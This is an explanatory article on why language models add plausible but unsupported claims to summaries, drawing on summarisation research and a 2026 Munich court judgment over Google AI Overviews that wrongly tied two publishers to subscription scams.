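# Why language models add plausible but unsupported claims when they summarise sources

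## What it means for a summary to go beyond its source

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to summarise articles, meeting transcripts, conversations and search results. The summaries read well, but they often contain claims that have no basis in the source. Many of these claims are hard to notice because they would fit most texts of the same kind. One search summary warned that a publisher ran subscription traps, but the page describing the traps was about a different company.

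Researchers call such output *hallucination*, a word they use in two senses. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written summaries that experts checked by hand, separates text that conflicts with knowledge about the world from text that does not stick to its input. Research on summaries mostly uses the second sense, in which a summary can contain hallucinations even when everything in it is true.

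### How a model writes a summary

The model receives an instruction ("summarise the following article") and the source as one string of text. Software splits this string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then writes the summary one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one and adds it to the text used for the next step. Some systems search for the sequence with the highest overall probability, while others draw each token at random in proportion to its probability.

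Let $x$ stand for the source together with the instruction, and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the summary. The model supplies $p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}, x)$, the probability of the next token given the input and the words already written. The probability of a whole summary of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}, x)$$

In this formula, the source $x$ only raises or lowers the probability of each token. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities of tokens, no factor tests whether a finished statement follows from $x$. Each probability also depends on the words already written and on the model's stored knowledge, meaning whatever it learned in training and can produce without a source. A token can therefore have a high probability because it continues the sentence in a familiar way, even when the source doesn't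 address the point.

Suppose a model is summarising a chat about who will collect a boy named Johnny from kindergarten, and the summary so far ends with "a conflict, as their". A noun like "son" or "child" now has to follow. If the speakers never mention how they are related to Johnny, any such noun is a guess, which the model made unavoidable one token earlier by writing "their".

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, compare the model's probability with a second one that leaves the source out, $p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$. This measures how likely the token would be whatever the source contained. The difference

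$$\log p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

gives the source's own contribution. For a stock phrase the first term can be high while the difference is close to zero, so a rule that selects by the first term alone will let the stock phrase through.

One hypothesis is that models fall back on frequent text when they are uncertain how to continue. Researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. They used summaries of 500 BBC articles, and annotators had marked the unsupported passages in these summaries. For BART, an older and much smaller model trained specifically to summarise, the average entropy was 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens. A second model showed a smaller gap in the same direction. This is a correlation, and part of it may arise because names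 and dates are hard to predict whether or not the source contains them, and are also where summaries tend to go wrong.

Which text is frequent depends on the topic. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, give the example of an article in which a spokesman for the Scottish Chambers of Commerce expected many businesses to have a successful 2017. In the summary, the organisation issued "a warning about the outlook for the economy". The system already used van der Poel and colleagues' correction, which penalises words that are common in general. Chae and colleagues attribute the error to the topic, since "warning" is particularly common in economic news.

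More recent models show a similar preference for the typical. In *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models short passages, such as one about Mary digging a hole. When the passage introduced Mary as a surprising person, the probability that she dug with a fork went up, but "shovel" remained more likely. On average, the typical word remained more likely in every model and every kind of context they tested, whereas human readers in earlier experiments tended to find the odd word easier to process once the context had prepared them for it. One reason is that a surprising person might dig with any of a hundred things, so the probability is spread too thinly for any single odd tool to overtake the shovel. The experiment did not involve summaries, and a summariser can usually copy the actual word from the source. The result is mostly relevant when the source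 omits a detail and the model is most likely to fill it in with the typical word.

### Supported and true are different properties

*Faithfulness* is a summary's agreement with its source, and *factuality* is its agreement with the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) did much to establish this distinction. One of its examples illustrates the difference with a BBC article, which reported that the Conservative MP Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London but did not give the year of the election. One model's summary placed the election in 2016, which is correct but not supported by the article.

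The same sentence named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin" and described him as seeking the Labour nomination. No Conservative MP of that name existed. The sentence therefore contained a correct addition, an invented name and the wrong party, all stated with equal confidence, and a reader with only the summary could not have told which part was correct.

A claim can also match its source and still be false. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls that Google's AI Overview, the model-written summary above its search results, once stated as fact that microscopic bees power computers. The claim appeared on the cited page, which was an April Fool's joke, so checking the summary against that page would not have revealed the error.

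### Contradicting the source and adding to it

A summary can conflict with its source or go beyond it, and Maynez and colleagues call these errors *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*. A summary makes an intrinsic error when it combines material from the source into a claim the source does not support, as when a summary of the Goldsmith article described his rival Sadiq Khan as a former mayor. It makes an extrinsic error when it adds material from elsewhere, such as the year 2016. Some later authors define the terms slightly differently. For Bao and colleagues, an intrinsic error must contradict the passage, and an extrinsic error must be both unsupported and not factual, so "2016" would not count as an error.

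*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaces these descriptions with logical conditions. Let $D$ be the source, $s$ a sentence of the summary and $E$ outside knowledge. $\vDash$ means "logically implies" and $\neg s$ means "not $s$".

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | $D \vDash s$ | The article mentions that Osaka got the 2007 athletics championships without a bidding process; the summary notes that the latest such award is not the first. |
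| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | The article has José Aldo defending his title for the eighth time; the summary gives the eighth defence to his challenger. |
| Out-Dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $E \cup D \vDash s$ | The article has Jack Nicklaus collecting his sixth green jacket; the summary has him winning the Masters golf tournament six times. |
| Fabricated | $D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $E \cup D \nvDash s$ | The article has five holes-in-one in a day equalling a record; the summary credits the record to one player's two. |

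The Out-Dependent label exists because annotators kept disagreeing about such sentences. Anyone who follows golf knows that the green jacket means a Masters title and wouldn't question the sentence. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled were Out-Dependent.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each summary of 500 BBC articles, and more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained an unsupported passage. Most of these passages were additions, and over 90% of the additions were also factually wrong, so the correct "2016" was an exception. These results show that a weak model's additions are rarely true. The proportions do not carry over to current systems, because the models tested are now several generations old and the dataset calls for one very compressed sentence per article.

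### Circumstantial inference

The material that stronger models add is more reasonable. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) call this *circumstantial inference*, which means drawing a plausible conclusion from hints in the source without direct evidence. In their opening example, Greg writes to Betsy, whom he calls "honey", that he has to stay late at work. She asks about Johnny. Greg hopes she can pick him up, but she is working long hours too, and she reminds him that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary describes a conflict over "their son Johnny", although neither of them calls Johnny their son.

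Most readers would guess the same. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a study of how to judge borderline summary sentences, describes common-sense inferences as combining at least one premise from the source with at least one from common sense that the source doesn't state. Here the chat supplies the pet name and the shared kindergarten run, and common sense adds that two people who talk like this about a child are usually his parents. That premise doesn't always hold, and no reference work will settle who Johnny's father is, whereas anyone can look up what a green jacket stands for. Under a strict reading of the conditions in the table, "their son" therefore counts as fabricated.

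Ferracane and colleagues used a one-line prompt to have GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, summarise dialogues from two standard collections, one of chats invented by linguists and one of everyday spoken conversations. Two linguists who work as fact-checkers first marked every passage that misrepresented the dialogue or lacked evidence in it. Their markings had a pairwise F1 score of 66.94%, where 100% would mean identical markings. A co-author who is an expert linguist then sorted the marked passages by type. For comparison, the team used existing annotations of older models' summaries of the same dialogues, including BART's.

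About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency. This rate was lower than the older models' but far higher than the under 5% that earlier researchers had reported for GPT-3 on news articles. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the two language models' errors, compared with 1% of BART's. The share of logical errors fell from more than half for the older models to 17% for the two language models.

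These are shares of errors, so a decline in other errors would also raise them, but that can explain little of the difference here. BART would have needed 38 times as many errors as the newer models to produce an equal number of circumstantial inferences, and its summaries were inconsistent less often than Alpaca's. The models also differed in size, training and summary length, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. BART had learned from human-written summaries of this kind of dialogue, while GPT-4 and Alpaca were given only an instruction and tended to write longer, freer summaries, which have more room for inference. The sorting of errors by type also rests on one person's judgement.

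The 38% is more meaningful because the fact-checkers were told not to mark additions that were common knowledge or logical inferences. They still marked "their son" as an unsupported addition.

The study covers only two models, and the GPT-4 version dates from 2023. Two later studies of newer models are similar, but neither repeats its design. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked 192 summaries by Llama-3.3-70B of conversations between people and an AI assistant. One of the paper's ten error types, "extrinsic context", covers explanations that the summariser supplies itself, such as saying that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". These additions were concentrated at the end of the summaries, where the model tended to add a closing comment. Overall, 70.3% of the summaries had at least one hallucination, but that figure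 includes misordered turns and small changes of meaning, so it is not comparable with the 23%.

In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on a task close to summarisation, answering questions about meetings. Across GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the largest class of failure was what they call overconfident paraphrase, at 27.3%. GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three, failed least often, and its distinctive failure was the fabricated action item. Meetings typically end with action items, so an invented one looks plausible. Neither study measures circumstantial inference as such. Together they make it unlikely that plausible additions disappeared in models after GPT-4, but they leave open whether the 38% would hold for a current model.

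### When an inference may be reasonable

Ferracane and colleagues do not think every circumstantial inference is a fault. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's description of conversation as a cooperative activity with rules, or maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, so they leave out what their listener already knows. A summary is for someone who was not there, so a summariser may help that reader by restoring the shared knowledge.

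They illustrate this with a dialogue in which Peyton complains of having asked for a video game many times, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The model's summary calls Peyton Cameron's daughter. On their reading, Cameron says "honey" because both speakers know that Peyton is Cameron's child, and stating it would break the maxim.

Grice's maxim gives speakers a reason to omit facts they share, which explains why a true fact might be missing from a conversation. It does not show that this particular fact is true, because a false claim would be missing from the transcript too, and the text alone would not let a reader distinguish the two cases. Greg also calls Betsy "honey", which helps the reader take them for a couple, so Peyton could be Cameron's partner.

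Maynez and colleagues had defended additions on other grounds, arguing that human authors bring background knowledge to a summary, as a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. They would accept an addition if it improves the summary and is factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. This rule works for the year of an election, which somebody can check, but not for an addition about Johnny, because the chat is the only evidence.

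Bao and colleagues adopted the idea that some hallucinations are harmless. They call an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. Their annotators found the label hard to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.748 for summaries that were either clean or clearly bad. It fell to 0.58 when doubtful cases had their own category and benign ones counted as clean. The sample consisted of cases on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so annotators would probably have disagreed less about ordinary summaries.

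Experts also miss additions that match what they expect. Ding and colleagues re-examined some of the same summaries and found one that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage mentioned only that it was the prize's 46th year. All the original annotators had marked the sentence as consistent with the passage.

Ferracane and colleagues offer a medical counterexample to their own argument. A doctor and a patient talk about blood sugar, and the summary records that the patient has diabetes. The summary draws a conclusion from a hint, as it did with Johnny, and Grice's reasoning fits this case even better, since a doctor and a patient who both know the diagnosis have no need to state it. But people also discuss blood sugar because a test is due, or because a relative has diabetes. A wrong guess about Johnny gives a reader a mistaken idea of someone's family, while a wrong guess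 about the patient puts a diagnosis that nobody made into the notes, stated as plainly as what the patient actually said.

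## The search summary that linked two publishers to scams

The warning about subscription traps led to a lawsuit. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims in its AI Overviews about two related publishing companies. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is an unusually detailed record of unsupported claims because the judges examined the overviews claim by claim. They could compare each claim with the linked pages, customer reviews submitted by Google and a sworn statement submitted by the publishers.

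### The two overviews

The parent company is a publishing house with twelve brands and sells their publications through an online shop called Verlagshaus24 ("publishing house 24"). Its subsidiary publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond, mostly on technology and history. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the shop's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, a German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word after the shop's name.

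LG München I includes screenshots of the overviews that appeared on 20 and 26 January. The text of 20 January began with "Yes". It went on to describe Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices and often seen as a scam, particularly in connection with subscription traps. The names of two other firms followed in brackets, one of them Medienverlag24 ("media publisher 24"). Next came a list of "features of the alleged scam":

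- Customers end up in paid subscriptions without knowing it, often after asking about a special topic.
- Anyone who does not pay gets letters from debt collectors.
- The shop does not unlock digital content that customers have paid for, and its support staff do not react.
- Hardly anyone answers the telephone, and written enquiries get no reply.
- The company uses several names, which makes it harder to trace. The examples included Medienverlag24.

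A section headed "What you can do" advised readers to refuse unjustified demands for money, object by registered letter, cancel in time, keep records and consult a specialised lawyer. The last sentence recommended extreme caution because this was a "known scam". The word "alleged" appeared only in the heading of the list.

Six days later the search produced a different text. It also began with "Yes", but then used the more cautious wording that there were "indications" of scams. It gave Medienverlag24 as another name for Verlagshaus24. It added the accusation that people received unexpected invoices for business directory entries and "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that many of them could not remember. The screenshot ends after a list of typical scams, but the judges also quote a heading, "What you should do", so the text probably went on to give advice.

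Both overviews linked to a law firm's article whose title begins "Beware of", and Google listed it as the first source. The article does not mention either publisher.

### Where the claims seem to come from

The table below groups the claims by their apparent origin. This grouping is an analysis of the judgment, not a finding of the court, which did not examine the model. The judgment also does not record what text the model received. As the judges describe the feature, clicking a link symbol opens search results that may be relevant as a reference or for further reading. The model may have written from those pages, or Google's software may have matched some of them to the text after it was written.

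| Claim | Apparent origin | Evidence in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sends invoices for directory entries and "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls (26 January) | Transferred from another company | The claim recognisably derives from the law firm's article, which never mentions the publishers |
| The shop is connected with Medienverlag24, or is the same business (both) | Added in combining material about different companies | No linked page makes the connection, and the sworn statement denies it |
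| The shop lures customers into subscription traps (20 January) | Escalated from customer reviews | The reviews concern poor service and the handling of orders and subscriptions |
| The company often changes its name to make itself harder to trace (20 January) | Mixed | Google submitted forum posts about name changes, but no linked page describes frequent switching between the names in question |
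| The shop demands money again after payment, does not unlock paid content and is unreachable (20 January) | May repeat individual reviews | The judges accepted this possibility, but anonymous reviews did not prove the claims |
| Customers who do not pay hear from a debt collector (20 January) | Unclear | Google submitted forum posts about debt collection, and the publishers did not show that the claim was untrue |
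| The arrangement into summary, features and advice | Produced by the system | None of the linked pages has this structure |

### A claim about one company attached to another

The telephone invoices are the easiest claim to trace. The judges considered the passage recognisably taken from the law firm's article, and Google offered no evidence that it was true of Verlagshaus24. The details are also so specific that transfer from the article is a much better explanation than coincidence. A shop that sells magazines to readers has little reason to sell directory entries to businesses, and a model filling in a generic description of a bad subscription shop would be unlikely to produce a "Premium Gold" package.

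The transfer depends on a missing step:

1. The company in the law firm's article sends invoices after telephone calls.
2. Verlagshaus24 is that company, or works with it.
3. Therefore Verlagshaus24 sends invoices after telephone calls.

The article would be reasonable evidence for step 3 if step 2 were true, but none of the linked pages contains step 2, and the publishers' sworn statement contradicts it. Google said it did not know whether the companies were connected, so its overviews had presented as fact a connection that Google could not confirm.

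The guess about Johnny's parents also needed a premise that was missing from the source, but most readers would have accepted that premise. The overview's claim depends on treating two businesses with similar names as the same business, which common sense doesn't justify. Readers still have no obvious reason to question the claim, because "also known as Medienverlag24" looks like background detail that a well-informed writer would add.

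The judgment does not explain why the system linked the two names. The names are similar, both include "publisher", and both businesses evidently came up in connection with complaints about invoices or subscriptions. Any of these could have contributed, and controlled experiments on irrelevant text have produced comparable transfers of information.

Maynez and colleagues would call this an intrinsic error if the article was part of the model's source. The article described the invoices, the packages and the telephone calls, and only their link to Verlagshaus24 was unsupported. A reader who searched the linked article for "Premium Gold" would presumably find it, but would have to check which company the article was about to notice the error.

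### Complaints that became accusations

Google defended the overviews partly with evidence about the publishers. It submitted negative reviews from several rating portals, in which customers described unfriendly service and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. According to Google, the parent company always gave the same standard reply. Google also submitted forum posts about unjustified payment reminders, debt collection, late or missing deliveries, and changes of name and web address.

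These complaints support some criticism of the shop, but the judges did not find the subscription traps in them. The reviewers complained about the service and the handling of subscriptions and orders, but their reviews did not describe people subscribing without knowing it. A customer whose magazine never arrives wanted the subscription, and the cause may be a badly run warehouse, whereas a subscription trap catches people who never meant to buy anything and normally requires the seller to deceive them. The overview of 20 January included the accusation of subscription traps, which the reviews did not support.

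The overview of 26 January also used the label "subscription traps", but applied it to difficulties with cancelling and extra charges for services that the price should have included. These are closer to the complaints that Google submitted, and neither is an unwitting subscription. The change in description under the same label suggests that the label did not come from any particular customer's complaint. It could have come from material about the other company, from the model's stored knowledge of consumer warnings, or from the search itself, since an answer confirming a scam has to describe one. The judgment does not provide enough information to choose between these explanations.

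The overviews also exaggerated how widespread the complaints were. They stated that Verlagshaus24 was "known for" dubious practices and that "many" of those affected had reported problems. The judges noted that a business is only known for something if a fairly large group of people knows about it. Bad reviews show that some customers were unhappy, but not what proportion were, or that the public associates the shop with fraud.

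The judges classified both the general accusation of dubious practices and the subscription-trap claim as opinions. Under German law, no one has to prove an opinion, but a court can consider whether it rests on true facts. The general accusation rested mainly on the supposed connection with the other companies, which the judges treated as untrue. They found no factual basis in the reviews for the subscription-trap claim.

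### Claims that may have had a source

Four of the claims are harder to assess: that the shop demands money from customers who have already paid, that it changes names and web addresses to make itself harder to trace, that it doesn't unlock paid digital content, and that it can't be reached by telephone and ignores written enquiries. The judges accepted that these might have come from individual reviews by unknown users, but still prohibited them. Because such claims can seriously damage a business, the burden was on Google to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough.

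The judges therefore treated the four claims as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings. This means that Google did not produce enough evidence in a preliminary procedure, and it leaves open whether a particular customer really did wait in vain for a digital magazine. There is more reason to doubt the connection with the other companies, because the publishers submitted evidence against it and Google had no substantial reply.

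Even accurate reviews might not have supported the four claims. Suppose a customer wrote that the shop had failed to unlock a magazine. This review would support the sentence "a customer complained that the shop did not unlock a magazine". The overview of 20 January left out the customer and presented the failure as the shop's general practice, so its claim would go beyond the review. In a related point, the judges observed that Google's system had formulated its own statements from the reviews, in words the reviews did not contain.

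The claim about changing names combines several of these problems. According to Google, the forum posts mentioned changes of name and web address, so part of the claim may have had a source. But the overview listed Medienverlag24, a separate company, as one of the business's names. It also said the changes were meant to make the business harder to trace. The judgment mentions no source for that motive, and many companies change a brand name or web address after a merger or redesign.

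### How the format changed the meaning

The judges considered the structure of the overviews important. The system began by answering "Yes" and arranged the material into an introductory summary, a list of features and a set of recommendations. The linked pages did neither. This arrangement resembles a consumer warning, which usually lists warning signs and then advises readers on how to protect themselves.

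A format like this can make a claim unsupported even when the wording is accurate. A customer's complaint that nobody answered the telephone suggests poor service, but listing it under the heading "features of the alleged scam" presents it as evidence of fraud. Someone who checked only the sentence against the review would miss the change, because the accusation is in the heading.

The advice also assumes that there is a scam. Telling people to object to debt collectors by registered letter is sensible if a fraudulent company is pursuing them. Most of the advice would fit almost any warning about subscription fraud, so it could be written with little information about Verlagshaus24. The list of features is more specific, but several of its details would also fit such a warning.

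The opening "Yes" may have influenced the rest of the overview, since text that begins by confirming a scam is more likely to continue with evidence for it than with doubts about it. Experiments on leading questions suggest that the search word may have had a similar effect. The case doesn't show how large either effect was, because the judgment does not include an overview for a neutral search, such as the shop's name alone.

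### Google's defence

Google mainly argued that an overview automatically displays other people's information, much like ordinary search results, and that Google does not adopt this information as its own. It added that the negative reviews and forum posts showed the claims had a basis on the web. The second argument is reasonable for the complaints about service, at least as an account of where they came from. It fails for the telephone invoices, because the article behind them is about a different company, and for the connection between the companies, which appears on none of the linked pages.

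At the hearing, Google also argued that users can compare an overview with its links, and that they know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges replied that users had little reason to check, because the overviews were complete and understandable on their own and did not indicate that they might be unreliable. The judges also said the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page.

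Checking the links may also fail to reveal the error. A user who opened the first one would have found a law firm's warning about a business with the same kind of invoices that the overview described. Unless the user noticed that the company had a different name, the article would have seemed to confirm the overview. An alias such as "also known as Medienverlag24" makes this more likely, because it explains the different name in advance.

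The judges thought that Google was better placed to check the overviews. It could compare each one with its source pages without contacting the people who ran those pages, but it had not done so even after the publishers complained. Google could check whether the pages supported the overview without investigating how well Verlagshaus24 treats its customers, and that check would have caught the claim about telephone invoices. It would have been less conclusive for the four claims that may repeat reviews, because the problem there is partly attribution and tone.

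### The two requests that the court refused

The publishers did not win on every point. The parent company objected to ten statements and the subsidiary to nine. The court refused the same two requests from each company.

One concerned the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to place the burden of proof on Google, since ordinary businesses use such agencies too. The publishers therefore had to show that the claim was untrue, but their sworn statement did not address it. As a result, the judgment does not establish whether the claim was true or which page it came from. A general claim about using debt collectors would be plausible for nearly any company that sends invoices, but the overview named a particular agency.

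The other request concerned the statement that the publishers "sell subscriptions in a dubious way and engage in debt collection". The judges wrote that neither overview contained this statement, and that it was at most a conclusion readers might draw. But the screenshot of 20 January in the same judgment ends by warning people who deal with Verlagshaus24 about a known scam that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and engages in debt collection. The judges may not have counted this sentence because, grammatically, the scam does the selling and not the publisher, but they do not give that reason and may have overlooked the sentence. Most readers would take it to be about Verlagshaus24.

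### The corrected overview and the appeal

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day, saying it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers resubmitted the complaint through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a text similar in important respects. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

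Later searches produced different overviews, some of which included a warning not to confuse the publisher's name with that of a "dubious" firm mentioned in a similar context. The system could therefore produce an answer that kept the names apart. Google attributed the disappearance of the old text to a revision through machine learning, but the judgment gives no details. The cause could have been a change to the model, different source pages or a specific correction for this search. The judges still granted the injunction, because Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to stop making the claims, and nobody could rule out their return.

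Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* on 12 June that Google had announced it would appeal. The ruling was not yet final. A company spokesperson said that the "vast majority" of overviews provide accurate information. Google also acknowledged that overviews can lose context or misinterpret material from the web, according to Ferra.ru's summary of a Reuters report, *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, written after the beginning of July, still described the judgment as preliminary relief that Google could appeal.

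The court held that the overviews were Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the protection that German law gives search engines for other people's pages. One of its reasons was that the publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked pages over claims those pages did not contain. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. A Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that an incorrect overview could in principle be unlawful, but PPC Land notes that it dismissed that case because the overview was not false.

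### Two similar cases

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent years reporting on criminal trials in and around Tübingen. In August 2024 the broadcaster SWR reported that Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that can search the web, had described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse. A likely explanation is that his name appeared as the author's on many articles about these crimes. The articles would then have connected him to the crimes as a reporter, and the chatbot misstated that connection. In the Munich case, by contrast, the law firm's article did not mention the publishers.

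Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025. The company alleges in its complaint that an AI Overview said the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices, and that the attorney general had never sued it. If so, the overview may have attached a lawsuit against other solar firms to Wolf River, much as the Munich overview attached another firm's invoices to Verlagshaus24. But the model could also have produced the claim from its stored knowledge of what such companies are often accused of.

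## How training teaches models to add plausible material

To attribute the usual offences to a company, a model must have learned which offences are usual. It learns most of this in *pretraining*, when developers train it to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. They then *fine-tune* it on examples of particular tasks, such as articles paired with summaries, and adjust it again using ratings of its answers. All three stages can encourage unsupported additions. The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning, because researchers have changed the example summaries and measured the effect on these additions.

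### The standard parts of a document

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's probabilities $\hat{p}$ to reduce the average loss on training texts $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. The model can lower the loss by learning anything that makes text easier to predict, including how a particular kind of document is usually arranged.

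A consumer warning typically names a company, describes the scheme, lists signs of fraud and ends with advice, such as keeping records and objecting in writing. A heading like "What you can do" is likely to follow the list of signs whichever company the page is about, so a model can learn to predict the heading, and much of the advice under it, without learning anything about the company. This does no harm in pretraining, because the model is predicting a page that somebody has already written. When the model writes its own page, the same probabilities produce the list and the advice whether or not there is any evidence of fraud. The Munich overview had this form, although none of the linked pages did. Invented action items in meeting notes fit the same pattern.

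A theoretical result helps to explain why models get the form of a document right more reliably than its particulars. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing valid text with the simpler task of recognising it. They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$, and assume that the training data contain no errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model "classifies" an item as valid if it gives the item a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items that it classifies wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in its own writing satisfies

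$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The middle term is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training data. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss further. If the model can't distinguish valid from invalid items at all, it misclassifies half of them, and the formula gives an error rate close to 1.

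Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because both follow patterns that recur throughout the training data. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, and Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate on them should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

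The layout of a consumer warning is a recurring pattern, like spelling, whereas the practices of one particular shop are closer to a birthday, which can't be inferred from patterns. A pretrained model should therefore be much better at writing the warning than at determining whether the shop deserves it. The paper does not discuss document types, so this extends its argument.

The result about facts that appear once in training applies to answers from memory. A model summarising an article can copy a birthday that was not in its training data. The general inequality also has a version for prompts, which can include an article, but Kalai and colleagues do not estimate how well models distinguish valid summaries from invalid ones. They also assume that the training data contains no errors, which is false for one of the best-known collections of summaries if "valid" means "supported by the article".

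### Example summaries that go beyond their articles

XSum is a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the sentence that the journalist placed above the article to introduce the story, and it often contains details that the rest of the article does not repeat. For example, the unsupported "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith was also in the journalist's sentence.

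Maynez and colleagues measured how common this was. For each of their 500 articles, three annotators checked the journalist's sentence and summaries by four models. The annotators had practised in two pilot rounds and were instructed to ignore the quality of the writing. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three had marked at least one word in it as unsupported. In the table, "added material" means extrinsic errors and "misused material" means intrinsic ones.

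| Writer of the summary | Any unsupported content | Added material | Misused material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that can copy words from the article | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |
| BBC journalist | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |

The journalists added material more often than any of the models did. The models were trained on such sentences by journalists, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have been unfaithful about as often as the journalists were.

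Imitation explains only part of the table, because the models misused the article's own material more than twice as often as the journalists did. The journalists knew the story, so their additions were presumably true, although nobody checked them. The models' additions were mostly false. Training had taught the models that an opening sentence often includes a year or a party, but it could not give them a journalist's knowledge of the correct year or party.

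An invented example shows how the loss produces this habit. Suppose that three in four reference summaries add a detail missing from the article, and that nothing in the articles indicates which ones do. Let $q$ be the model's probability of adding a detail. Its average loss on this choice is

$$L(q) = -0.75\log q - 0.25\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.75$, where it is about 0.56 with natural logarithms. A nearly faithful model with $q = 0.05$ would have a loss of about 2.26, so training would push it to add details more often. At $q = 0.75$, a system that draws words at random in proportion to their probability will add a detail about three times in four, and one that always takes the more probable option will add one every time. Real summaries involve many such choices, and an article usually provides some clues, so the numbers would differ in practice.

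Of the two similarly designed transformers in the table, the one pretrained on general text was unfaithful somewhat less often than the one that started with random parameters. Annotators judged 7.8% of the pretrained model's summaries to be unfaithful but true, compared with 4.6% for the other, which suggests that knowledge from pretraining sometimes supplied the right detail.

### What happens when researchers change the examples

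The similar rates in the table could be a coincidence, so experiments that change the references are better evidence of cause. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) divided the XSum training data into about 50,000 clean examples and 150,000 potentially noisy ones, whose references contained names or other entities missing from the article. When the total number of examples was fixed, models trained on a larger share of potentially noisy examples produced fewer factual entities, as judged by the paper's own classifier.

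The same models scored higher on ROUGE, the standard measure of how many words a summary shares with its reference, apparently because correct guesses often match the reference. For the model trained only on noisy examples, the classifier judged 7,358 entities to be true but missing from the source. About half of these also appeared in the journalist's reference sentence, compared with only 12.7% of the additions it judged false. A developer who compared models by ROUGE alone could therefore have chosen the one that guessed more.

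Filtering out unsupported reference summaries has helped in other experiments. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022), BART models trained on filtered versions of XSum and XLSum, a similar dataset in many languages, did best on every automatic measure that doesn't use the reference summary. One of these measured how informative the summaries were, so the filtered models had not become more faithful just by including less information.

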